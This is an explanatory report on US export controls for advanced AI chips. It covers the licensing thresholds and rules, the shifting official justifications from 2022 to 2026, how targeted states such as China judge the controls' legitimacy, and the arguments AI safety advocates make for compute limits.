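# Strategic competition and AI safety as reasons for US chip controls, and how excluded states judge them

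## What are the US chip controls, and what does it mean for them to be seen as legitimate?

The US chip controls require a government licence to export advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. The first controls date from October 2022. US officials have defended them mainly by arguing that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces and that the United States needs to stay ahead in AI. Many AI safety advocates support the same rules because they think limits on computing power lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. China is the main target, and its government regards the controls as an attempt to hold the country back.

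The disagreement matters in practice because an international agreement to limit dangerous AI development would probably need China's participation, and a government that sees every safety argument as a pretext has little reason to join.

### Compute and who can withhold it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Both mostly involve multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games, suit this work because they perform many multiplications at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that AI's demand for computing doubles every six to ten months. A developer who cannot buy leading chips can still build models, but needs more chips, electricity and ingenuity to get the same result.

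Governments that want to influence AI can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to see. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for preferring compute: outsiders can detect the buildings and power supplies that large training runs need, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and the number of operations a chip performs roughly measures what its owner can do with it.

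Refusing to sell chips works only while there are few sellers. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists the main suppliers. Nvidia and AMD, both American, are among the leading chip designers. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA lead the market for chip design software. ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States supply the manufacturing machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron held the whole market for high-bandwidth memory in 2023. Chinese firms also make AI chips, but Del Sozzo and colleagues put the production capacity of companies such as Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025.

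Much of the chip industry is outside the United States, so Washington persuades allies to adopt similar rules, as Japan and the Netherlands have done. It also uses the foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Whether an exporter needs a licence, and how likely BIS is to grant it, depends on the chip's performance, its destination, the end user, the intended use and any later re-export.

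Performance comes first. BIS measures it as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 reflects the multiplication and addition in each step, and b is the length in bits of the numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the strictest class includes any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get round the limit with many small, efficient chips. A second class covers some weaker products, starting at a TPP of 1,600 or 2,400 depending on their density.

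Nvidia's H200 has a peak rate of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which already counts multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. That is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so a shipment to China needs a licence. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then added a second threshold, at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. For chips below both figures, BIS now decides case by case when the exporter ships from the United States to a user in China or Macau. The H200 qualifies, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, roughly 3.5 times the H200's, and applications to export it to China still face a presumption of denial. The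 H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export, has a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 threshold.

Under case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. A laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications. The buyer must screen its customers so that parties under US restrictions cannot use the chips remotely.

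The destination and user tests can override all this. China is in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under US arms embargoes. A company headquartered in one of those countries faces the presumption of denial even when it wants H200s for an office in Europe, and so does a trader abroad who wants to resell H200s to a buyer in China. BIS also keeps lists of named firms that need licences for a wider range of goods. It has a rule covering those firms' affiliates too, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

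For years the controls had a large gap, because BIS did not count renting out computing power as an export. A Chinese company could lawfully use chips in a Malaysian data centre that it could not have imported. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (equivalent to about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also covers later changes of use. It adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,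 with an exclusion for qualifying buyers whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States.

### Reason, motive, design and effect

Arguments about the controls often conflate four things that may not match. The stated reason is what officials say publicly. The motive is why they actually acted. The design is what the rule contains, including its thresholds, exceptions and conditions. The effect is what happens afterwards.

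The H200 rule shows how far a control's stated justification and its motive can diverge. BIS justified the rule by the need to keep the country's "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leadership in AI. The motive is harder to establish. Washington made its approval of H200 sales conditional on a 25% fee, so revenue may have played a part. Pressure from industry or the wider bargaining with Beijing may have too, and different officials may have wanted different things. It can even be unclear who wrote a rule. BIS (2026) announced the November rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

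As written, the January rule relaxed the controls considerably. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that access to the H200 cuts the gap in theoretical performance between the best chip in the United States and the best exportable one from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, assuming that the controls work and that no outside supplier offers a comparable chip. The effect in practice was much smaller. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers held licences but deliveries were still negligible. Beijing was itself restricting imports. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported a limited first flow of chips to ByteDance and Tencent, which each had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping altogether, according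 to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Counting only the chips that arrived would therefore make US policy look stricter than it was.

A pretext here means a stated reason that differs from the real motive. A gap between a rule's stated reason and its effect is weaker evidence of pretext than people tend to assume, because bad drafting can also produce one. The 2022 controls applied only to chips that exceeded both a TPP limit and a limit on the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to China. BIS added them to the controls in 2023. The drafters had misjudged the technology, but that is very little evidence about whether they were sincere.

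### Three rationales and containment

The military rationale is that chips would strengthen a rival's weapons, intelligence services or codebreaking. For example, the January rule requires an exporter to certify that the sale does not breach the separate US controls on military uses and users. On this view, a chip in a hospital is harmless unless someone diverts it.

Under the lead rationale, the United States should stay as far ahead in AI as it can. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave the best-known version in September 2022, when he called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. By this reasoning, the hospital's chip does matter somewhat, because it adds to the rival's total compute and experience.

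The safety rationale holds that limiting compute lowers the risk of accidents, misuse or loss of control of AI, regardless of who would be harmed. The European Union's AI Act applies this idea, though it controls no exports. As Ansari describes it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is the same for French and Chinese developers. None of the conditions BIS lists in the preamble to its January rule concerns how buyers will test or supervise the AI systems they build.

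A measure has a mixed rationale when officials or advocates defend it with two or more of these reasons at once. This is not improper, and most laws have several purposes.

Containment is a policy of holding back a rival's overall development, whatever the rival does with the technology. Governments seldom claim containment as a purpose, so the term usually comes from outside observers. CSIS, for example, describes the 2022 controls as a sequence of restrictions meant to trap China in a "technological cul-de-sac". Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for civilian as well as military purposes.

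The lead rationale is hard to separate from containment. A country can widen its lead over another by moving faster itself, for example by funding research. An export control does little to speed up the US directly, so it widens the lead by slowing the other side. A US official may sincerely want only to stay ahead, but a Chinese official will still experience a measure that holds back China's own technology. The US can therefore describe a rule as preserving its lead while China describes the same rule as containment.

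### What perceived legitimacy means

The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defined legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within some shared system of norms, values and beliefs. Legitimacy therefore depends on the audience, and the same licence rule may be seen as legitimate in Washington, partly legitimate in The Hague and not legitimate in Beijing. Suchman also distinguished approval based on the audience's own interests from approval on moral grounds. For example, a state might tolerate the controls because it gains from them, without thinking them right.

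Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those a rule affects that it is rightful and that they should respect it. A rule can be legal, effective or morally justified without being seen as legitimate. BIS bases its rules on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the agency issue them without first inviting public comment. The Act gives the rules legal standing in the US, but it gives a Chinese official no reason to respect them. Similarly, a blockade can be fully effective even if everyone behind it thinks it is a crime. And a control might be morally justified, because the danger it averts is real, even if its targets refuse to believe that it is justified.

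In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed moral standards for when a global institution has the right to rule, as distinct from when people believe that it does. In their account, it should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, deliver benefits that the feasible alternatives would not, and follow its declared goals and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough information to contest what it does. Buchanan and Keohane had bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, so their standards would apply directly to an international compute regime but apply only by analogy to the present controls, which one government's licensing office administers. Two of the standards are especially relevant when strategic and safety reasons are mixed, because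 outsiders can check conduct against declared goals only if the goals are clear, and can contest a decision only if they know something about its grounds.

### What would count as evidence

Nobody can observe a government's beliefs, and each of the available signs has other possible causes.

Official statements are the easiest evidence to find and the easiest to produce. A foreign ministry that condemns a control may mean it, or it may be bargaining for better terms or addressing its own public. A ministry that says nothing may just want its country's next shipment to go through. US officials who profess a concern for safety are also trying to influence their audience.

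Compliance costs money, which makes it harder to fake, but it mostly concerns firms. CSIS cites investigations that found smuggled orders worth more than $100 million. However, a large enough profit can lead smugglers to break rules they consider fair, and a large enough penalty can make companies obey rules they despise. The conduct of states in the middle, such as Malaysia and Singapore, is slightly better evidence of whether the controls are seen as legitimate, because their governments choose how hard to enforce another country's rule. But they too may be acting from fear of losing their own supply.

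China has responded to the controls with restrictions on critical minerals and an investigation of an old Nvidia acquisition. It may be retaliating because it feels wronged, but it could equally be seeking leverage. Other states may bitterly resent the controls but stay quiet because they have few means of retaliating.

Investment in substitutes shows that a state does not expect to rely on the supplier, and a strong example is a government rationing H200 imports that its companies wanted. Such behavior is weaker evidence of whether the state considers the controls legitimate, because any large economy would want its own source of an essential input, even if it accepted the supplier's reasons for withholding it. Del Sozzo and colleagues recall that Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and that American and continental manufacturers acquired the technology anyway. Those manufacturers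 had enough commercial reason to do so, whatever they thought of British law.

A state's willingness to join safety arrangements is the closest indicator of whether it sees the controls as legitimate, especially when joining means accepting inspection or limits on its own laboratories. A state that joins while the chip controls remain in force has at least not concluded that all talk of AI safety is a trick. Refusal is harder to interpret, because a government might fear that the checks would expose its secrets or doubt that they would work. Ansari finds that the technical means most useful for verifying a treaty, such as meters built into the chips, are also the least mature.

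## What reasons has the US government given for the controls?

US officials have defended the chip controls on military grounds since 2022, but their other reasons have changed. The rules issued under President Biden also cited human rights, and officials added the misuse of AI by non-experts as a reason in late 2024. From 2025, under President Trump, officials also spoke openly about revenue and bargaining with Beijing. The table sorts the reasons they gave at each step, counting misuse by non-state actors as a safety reason.

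| Date | Measure | Reasons stated |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Sullivan's speech on technology policy | Lead; military |
| October 2022 | First chip controls | Military; human rights |
| October 2023 | Controls on more chips and more countries | Military; human rights; lead |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more manufacturing equipment | Military; human rights; lead; safety (misuse) |
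| January 2025 | Diffusion framework, a worldwide licensing system | Military; human rights; lead; safety (misuse) |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Lead; military; commercial |
| July and August 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 in China, for 15% of the revenue | Commercial; lead; bargaining |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Permission to sell the H200 in China, for a 25% payment | Lead; commercial |
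| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and licences for five more countries | Military, including cyber-attacks and disinformation |

### A speech about the lead and a rule about the military

The first reason the government gave was the need to keep a large technological lead. On 16 September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan told a technology summit that the United States had previously used export controls on a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He thought this was no longer enough, and said that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ...".

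A sliding scale allows a rival's chips to improve as long as American chips improve too, but a policy of keeping the largest possible lead does not, because every advance by the rival shrinks the lead. Sullivan also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and eventually weaken their forces, as well as prevent harm.

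BIS issued the first chip controls three weeks later and justified them differently. The background section of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) mostly lists military uses. According to BIS, China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to improve radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also objected to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. It noted China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 but did not repeat Sullivan's phrase about the lead.

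A year later, a public commenter asked about the connection, quoting Sullivan and warning that the United States would struggle to keep such a lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that Sullivan's speech had previewed the administration's policy and that the 2022 controls were consistent with it. BIS described that policy in military and human rights terms, so it accepted the speech as a guide to the controls without accepting the plain meaning of its best-known line.

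In the same document BIS denied that the controls were "protective trade measures". Yet it told another commenter that the best policy would both restrict key technologies where security required it and promote the technological leadership of the United States and its allies. The law that BIS works under, the Export Control Reform Act, makes it easy to combine these aims because it treats American leadership in science and technology as a requirement of national security. Under the Act, BIS is also supposed to avoid controls that would damage that leadership, so officials defending a control and chip companies opposing it can both cite the Act.

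### Why the first rule fits two readings

The October 2022 rule makes sense both as a narrow military measure and as a broad attempt to slow Chinese AI, because the same chips have civilian and military uses. For example, a large cluster can train a chatbot or help design a missile.

On the narrow reading, BIS had to cover civilian buyers because it could not tell them apart from military ones. Its earlier controls on assistance by Americans generally applied only when the person knew that the work would contribute to a prohibited use. BIS argued that this no longer worked because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and defence industries. An exporter might believe that a customer was a commercial laboratory and still supply a weapons programme. The rule also covered only the most powerful chips, which fits this reading.

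On the broad reading, the rule did what Sullivan had asked for. BIS presumed it would refuse nearly every application, even when the buyer had no known military connection. BIS also wrote that it would be against US interests for China to become able to make such chips itself, which goes well beyond keeping particular chips out of particular weapons.

Even the main exception is ambiguous. BIS agreed to consider applications case by case when manufacturing equipment was going to a plant in China whose owner was headquartered in the United States or a friendly country. Such a plant is less likely to supply the Chinese army, so the exception fits the narrow reading. But BIS based the exception on the owner's nationality rather than on what the plant made, as one would expect if the aim was to hold back Chinese companies.

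If BIS had given civilian buyers a workable way to prove how they use the chips, that would have supported the narrow reading. It offered no such process in 2022, though it could reply that no proof from a Chinese company would be credible. That reply became harder to defend in January 2026, when BIS decided that customer screening and certification were good enough for the H200. Either BIS had changed its judgement of these checks, or it had reasons for the earlier refusals beyond the difficulty of checking.

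### "Small yard, high fence"

The Biden administration answered the charge of containment with the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small set of technologies. Sullivan (2023) set out the idea in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He argued that the restrictions covered a narrow slice of technology and a few countries that were challenging the United States militarily. He denied that the restrictions were the technology blockade that Beijing described.

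The defence is partly convincing. Most trade between the two countries needed no chip licence, and BIS said it had not meant to affect China's production of older types of chips. A small yard also has practical advantages, because officials can check a short list of products properly and allies are more willing to copy restrictions that cost their own companies little.

Critics objected that the controls kept expanding. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the October 2023 update as a "bigger yard" and a "higher fence". BIS extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. The update also covered weaker data centre chips and some high-end gaming chips. According to CSET, it was the first to use the location of a company's headquarters to prevent evasion. The law firm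 Arnold & Porter made the same point in the title of its advisory, *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

Officials said the October 2023 update closed gaps in the existing controls. In BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the update kept a "clear focus on military applications". Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export licensing, said that "our policy intent has not changed at all", according to WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, an edited transcript of a briefing that November. The details partly support them. Nvidia had designed chips to fall just outside the 2022 limits, and BIS feared that Chinese buyers would obtain chips through third countries. The update therefore extended licence requirements to more countries. For those not under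 US arms embargoes, BIS generally presumed approval unless the buyer had a parent company in an embargoed country, so the main effect was to let the US government see where the chips went.

A government with a narrow aim would also have to update its controls as the technology and the evasion changed, so their growth alone is weak evidence of a hidden purpose. The December 2024 update is harder to explain this way. That update, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), restricted more manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. BIS also made the new argument that it could use export controls to impede China's chip industry because China wants a world-class military by 2049 and its leaders consider an "independent and controllable" chip industry essential to that goal.

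This extends the military rationale from chips that might end up in weapons to the industry that makes the chips. BIS applied it only to advanced chips, but the reasoning has no obvious limit, because a modern army also depends on its country's steel, software and electricity. In the same passage, BIS mentioned harm to the technology leadership of the United States and its allies. By the end of 2024, the official case included holding back a whole Chinese industry, although BIS still gave military reasons for doing so.

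### From withholding chips to selling them

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some AI models. The White House defended it in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as a way to prevent misuse and to keep AI worldwide built on US technology. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

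The new administration also wanted the world's AI to be built on American technology, but it put more emphasis on exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed selling the full American "stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American-led AI alliance, arguing that these countries would otherwise buy from rivals. The plan still supported the controls and proposed tighter enforcement. It described denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security.

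Policy towards China was less consistent. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the H20 restriction as leverage in trade talks with China in Geneva and London. In August Trump said that Nvidia had agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, after he first asked for 20%. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip.

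Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 in December 2025, with a 25% payment to the US government. He promised conditions that would protect national security, and said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. In the preamble to the January 2026 rule that put the decision into effect, BIS mentioned neither the payment nor the taxpayers. It said the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States. China could buy an older generation of chip, in numbers tied to American sales, but not the newest chips. This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, so officials in the two administrations meant different things when they spoke of leadership.

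The payment probably explains part of the rule's design. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications, so a direct charge would have been open to challenge. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the new policy came alongside higher US tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. BIS made the more lenient review available only for chips exported from the United States after testing there. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so those chips have to enter the United States first, and the government can charge a tariff when they do. BIS justified the testing as an independent check on the chips' performance, and it may well serve that purpose too.

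### Can a security measure have a price?

Revenue sharing is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls are necessary for security. If an H20 would strengthen the Chinese military, it would do so just as much after Nvidia paid the US Treasury 15% of the price, whereas limiting the number sold or checking the customers would reduce the danger. Critics therefore argue that the administration was either restricting a harmless chip or allowing sales of a dangerous one.

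This overlooks chips that are only slightly dangerous. A government may reasonably accept a small risk for a large enough benefit, as it does when it sells weapons abroad. But it is then weighing security against money, so it can still call the control useful on balance but can no longer easily call it indispensable.

The administration's main reply is that the sales serve security. Officials described the H20 as obsolete by American standards. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei, which would use the revenue to develop chips that could compete with Nvidia's worldwide. On this view, selling older chips protects the American lead, and the payment is an additional benefit.

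Whether that is right depends on what Chinese companies would do without the American chips. If they would buy as many from Huawei instead, the sales do little harm to the United States and keep some customers loyal. If Huawei could not supply enough, the sales mostly add to China's total compute. Huawei and its Chinese competitors have little production capacity, so the second case is more likely in the short run. The administration's argument is stronger over a longer period, since Huawei could use the revenue from a protected market to expand. Beijing's limits on imports complicate both cases, because they protect Huawei's market even when Washington allows sales.

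The use of chip controls in trade talks is weaker evidence against a security purpose. In November 2025 the United States agreed to suspend its rule on the affiliates of listed companies, while China suspended new controls on rare earths. States bargain even with measures they believe they need. In arms control treaties, for example, they give up missiles they built for real security reasons. Rare earths also go into American weapons, so Washington was partly trading one security interest for another. Still, Bessent's remark showed Beijing that at least some controls were negotiable, whatever their original purpose.

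### The remote access rule

The government returned to restriction with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the aim is to stop foreign actors from using computing power based on US technology against American interests. It lists the dangers as more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and "weaponized disinformation". BIS added Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to the countries that need licences because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would be diverted. It did not accuse these five governments of misusing AI.

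Like the 2022 rule, this one supports both readings. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. BIS explained that these systems do not pose the same threat. A government trying to hold back every part of China's digital economy would probably not have exempted a technology so profitable to the country's largest internet companies. BIS also reviews applications case by case, without presuming that it will refuse them.

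BIS said openly that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced AI models on American chips. The licence requirement applies even to a Chinese company with no known military customers once its use of a data centre passes the threshold. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US licensing system. These trade penalties would punish states that are not themselves the security threat for failing to enforce an American rule.

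The rule's origins add to the uncertainty about the government's motive. Specialists were surprised by the announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) presented the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster mentioned worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. Political pressure may explain the timing, but BIS had been worried about Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres since at least 2023, when it asked for public comments on cloud computing.

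### Misuse appears in the rules, loss of control does not

The first rule already concerned the misuse of AI in one sense, because BIS feared what the Chinese state would do with it. That fear is part of the military rationale, perhaps with human rights added. A safety rationale would also cover harm by people no government controls, and harm that affects China as much as the United States.

BIS came close to giving AI safety as a reason in October 2023. A commenter wrote that AI and supercomputers, if left unmonitored, might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the whole world, and the agency's entire reply was "BIS agrees." BIS was more specific in its December 2024 passage on high-bandwidth memory, where it warned that advanced AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). It did not restrict this concern to China. In January 2025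 BIS gave a similar justification for the diffusion framework, citing the danger that wider access to AI would help malicious actors make chemical or biological weapons or mount cyber-attacks.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it, even if they are careful and mean no harm. BIS did not mention this danger when it explained the October 2022 and December 2024 rules or the H200 decision, and it is not among the dangers listed in the November 2026 rule. The November 2026 rule uses "super intelligence" throughout as another name for AI, as a 2026 executive order directed agencies to do. AI safety researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people.

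Kendler came closest to an exception in her 2023 briefing, when she said that experts were working out which technologies to restrict to keep China from obtaining "dangerous absolute capabilities" that future AI models might develop. In the same sentence she spoke of keeping "a relative AI advantage over China for military and national security purposes". An absolute capability is dangerous whoever has it, so her words could express a safety concern. But she wanted to limit China's access, and she did not suggest in that sentence that American companies should have less of the same capability.

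This silence does not prove that the Biden administration was indifferent to loss of control. Export law governs what leaves the country, so BIS could not have used these rules to limit an American company's training runs at home. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did require the Commerce Department to collect data on some large training runs. Kendler said this work was on the same broad topic but was unrelated to the chip rule's request for comments. The administration thus had a domestic AI safety policy but kept it formally separate from the controls on China.

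### The chip bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to write the controls into law, partly because the executive branch has loosened them so easily. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology directly. BIS lacks that power now, so the November rule instead regulates the shipment and transfer of chips to data centres. Supporters of the bill argue that a ban on selling chips makes little sense if a Chinese company can rent the same chips online.

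The AI OVERWATCH Act would go further by giving Congress the power to block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 by a large bipartisan majority. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, compared chip sales to major arms sales, which Congress already reviews. In the Senate, the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025, which would stop the government, for 30 months, from relaxing the limits. They cited both national security and the American lead in AI.

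The GAIN AI Act is based on a commercial argument and would make chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators removed it from the final text. The administration still adopted a similar idea in its conditions for H200 exports. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

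## Why do AI safety advocates support them?

AI safety advocates support the chip controls partly because they worry about losing control of AI systems. This is one of their main reasons, though US officials have not given it as a reason for the controls. The advocates include researchers, company staff, funders and writers, and some were interested in chips well before the government acted. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of compute as a chokepoint to researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and singles out a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

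People from these circles later worked on the policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one of the officials behind the October 2022 controls was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Safety may therefore have been one of the motives, although BIS did not state it. However, an official's earlier research is weak evidence of why a government acted.

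The safety case for the controls consists of five arguments. They have different premises, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

### A lead gives the leader time to slow down

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He thought that neither the United States nor China would slow down if they were level, but that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called this lead a "buffer" that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

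A simple calculation shows how long such a buffer lasts. Let L be the lead, in months of progress at the leader's normal pace, and let the follower advance at r times that pace. If the leader pauses for T months, the remaining lead is

L − rT

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, so the pause can last up to L/r months. A leader that is 6 months ahead can pause for 6 months if the follower keeps its normal pace (r = 1), or for 12 months if the follower moves half as fast (r = 0.5). In Amodei's example, a 6-month pause would reduce a 24-month lead to 18 months if r = 1, or to 21 months if r = 0.5.

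Chip controls could help by slowing the follower to a fraction r of the leader's normal pace. While the leader works at that pace, its lead grows by 1 − r months every month, so a follower at half speed falls another six months behind each year. Once the leader pauses, a slower follower also takes longer to catch up.

The argument assumes that the follower would keep working while the leader paused, since the leader wouldn't need a lead if both paused. It also assumes that researchers can use the extra months to make systems safer, and that r, the follower's speed relative to the leader's pace before the pause, stays low. The last assumption is doubtful because copying is often easier than inventing. If r rose to 1.5, a six-month lead would last only four months.

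The calculation does not depend on why the leader wants to be ahead. A larger L and a smaller r are always better, and Sullivan likewise called for as large a lead as possible. Safety advocates who accept this argument therefore support the same measure as people who want the lead for strategic reasons. Their policies differ only when the leader has a chance to pause, because safety advocates want the lead so that those months can be spent on a pause, which strategists see as a disadvantage.

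It is far from certain that American developers would use the time this way. Amodei himself wrote in January 2026 that stopping or substantially slowing AI was untenable, and he hoped only for a "slight moderation", though he returned to the subject of pacing in an essay that September. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier version of the argument in 2024, writing that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead for safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that he assumed the government would care about safety, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

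The United States may not need a lead over China to adopt ordinary safety rules. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such rules cost too little to decide the race. A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, summarizes the estimate as at most 1–2% of training costs, while export policy could move the US compute advantage from 30-fold to 1.7-fold. If that is right, the United States could require testing even in a close race, and the lead would matter only if safety required months of delay.

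### Fewer developers near the frontier means less racing

A developer with close competitors loses more by delaying a release. If chip controls push some developers out of the leading group, those who remain should feel less pressure to skip safety tests. This assumes that the developers pushed out were causing much of the pressure.

In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company. Without the Chinese company, the American companies would still be competing and have strong commercial reasons to hurry. Amodei answered that one law can bind all the American companies, but there is no authority above the United States and China.

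The benefit therefore depends on Congress or the states passing such a law. Amodei proposed one in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Third parties would test the most powerful models, and the government could block those with unacceptable risks. Without such a law, chip controls would do little to change the race among American companies.

### Some buyers would use the chips dangerously

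AI safety advocates have two separate worries. A developer with weak safeguards might release a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, whatever its government wants. A repressive government might also use a model with excellent safeguards to watch its citizens. Amodei puts more weight on repression. He argues that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, that people sometimes refuse, and that AI could remove this limit. He compared selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

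The argument works only if denying China the chips prevents the harm. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were never likely to keep a Chinese lab from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but could keep it from getting a million, because a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars is hard to hide. The controls should therefore limit the largest training projects more than smaller uses. China was already using facial recognition for surveillance in Xinjiang before the 2022 controls, so the argument depends on how much harm more powerful AI would add.

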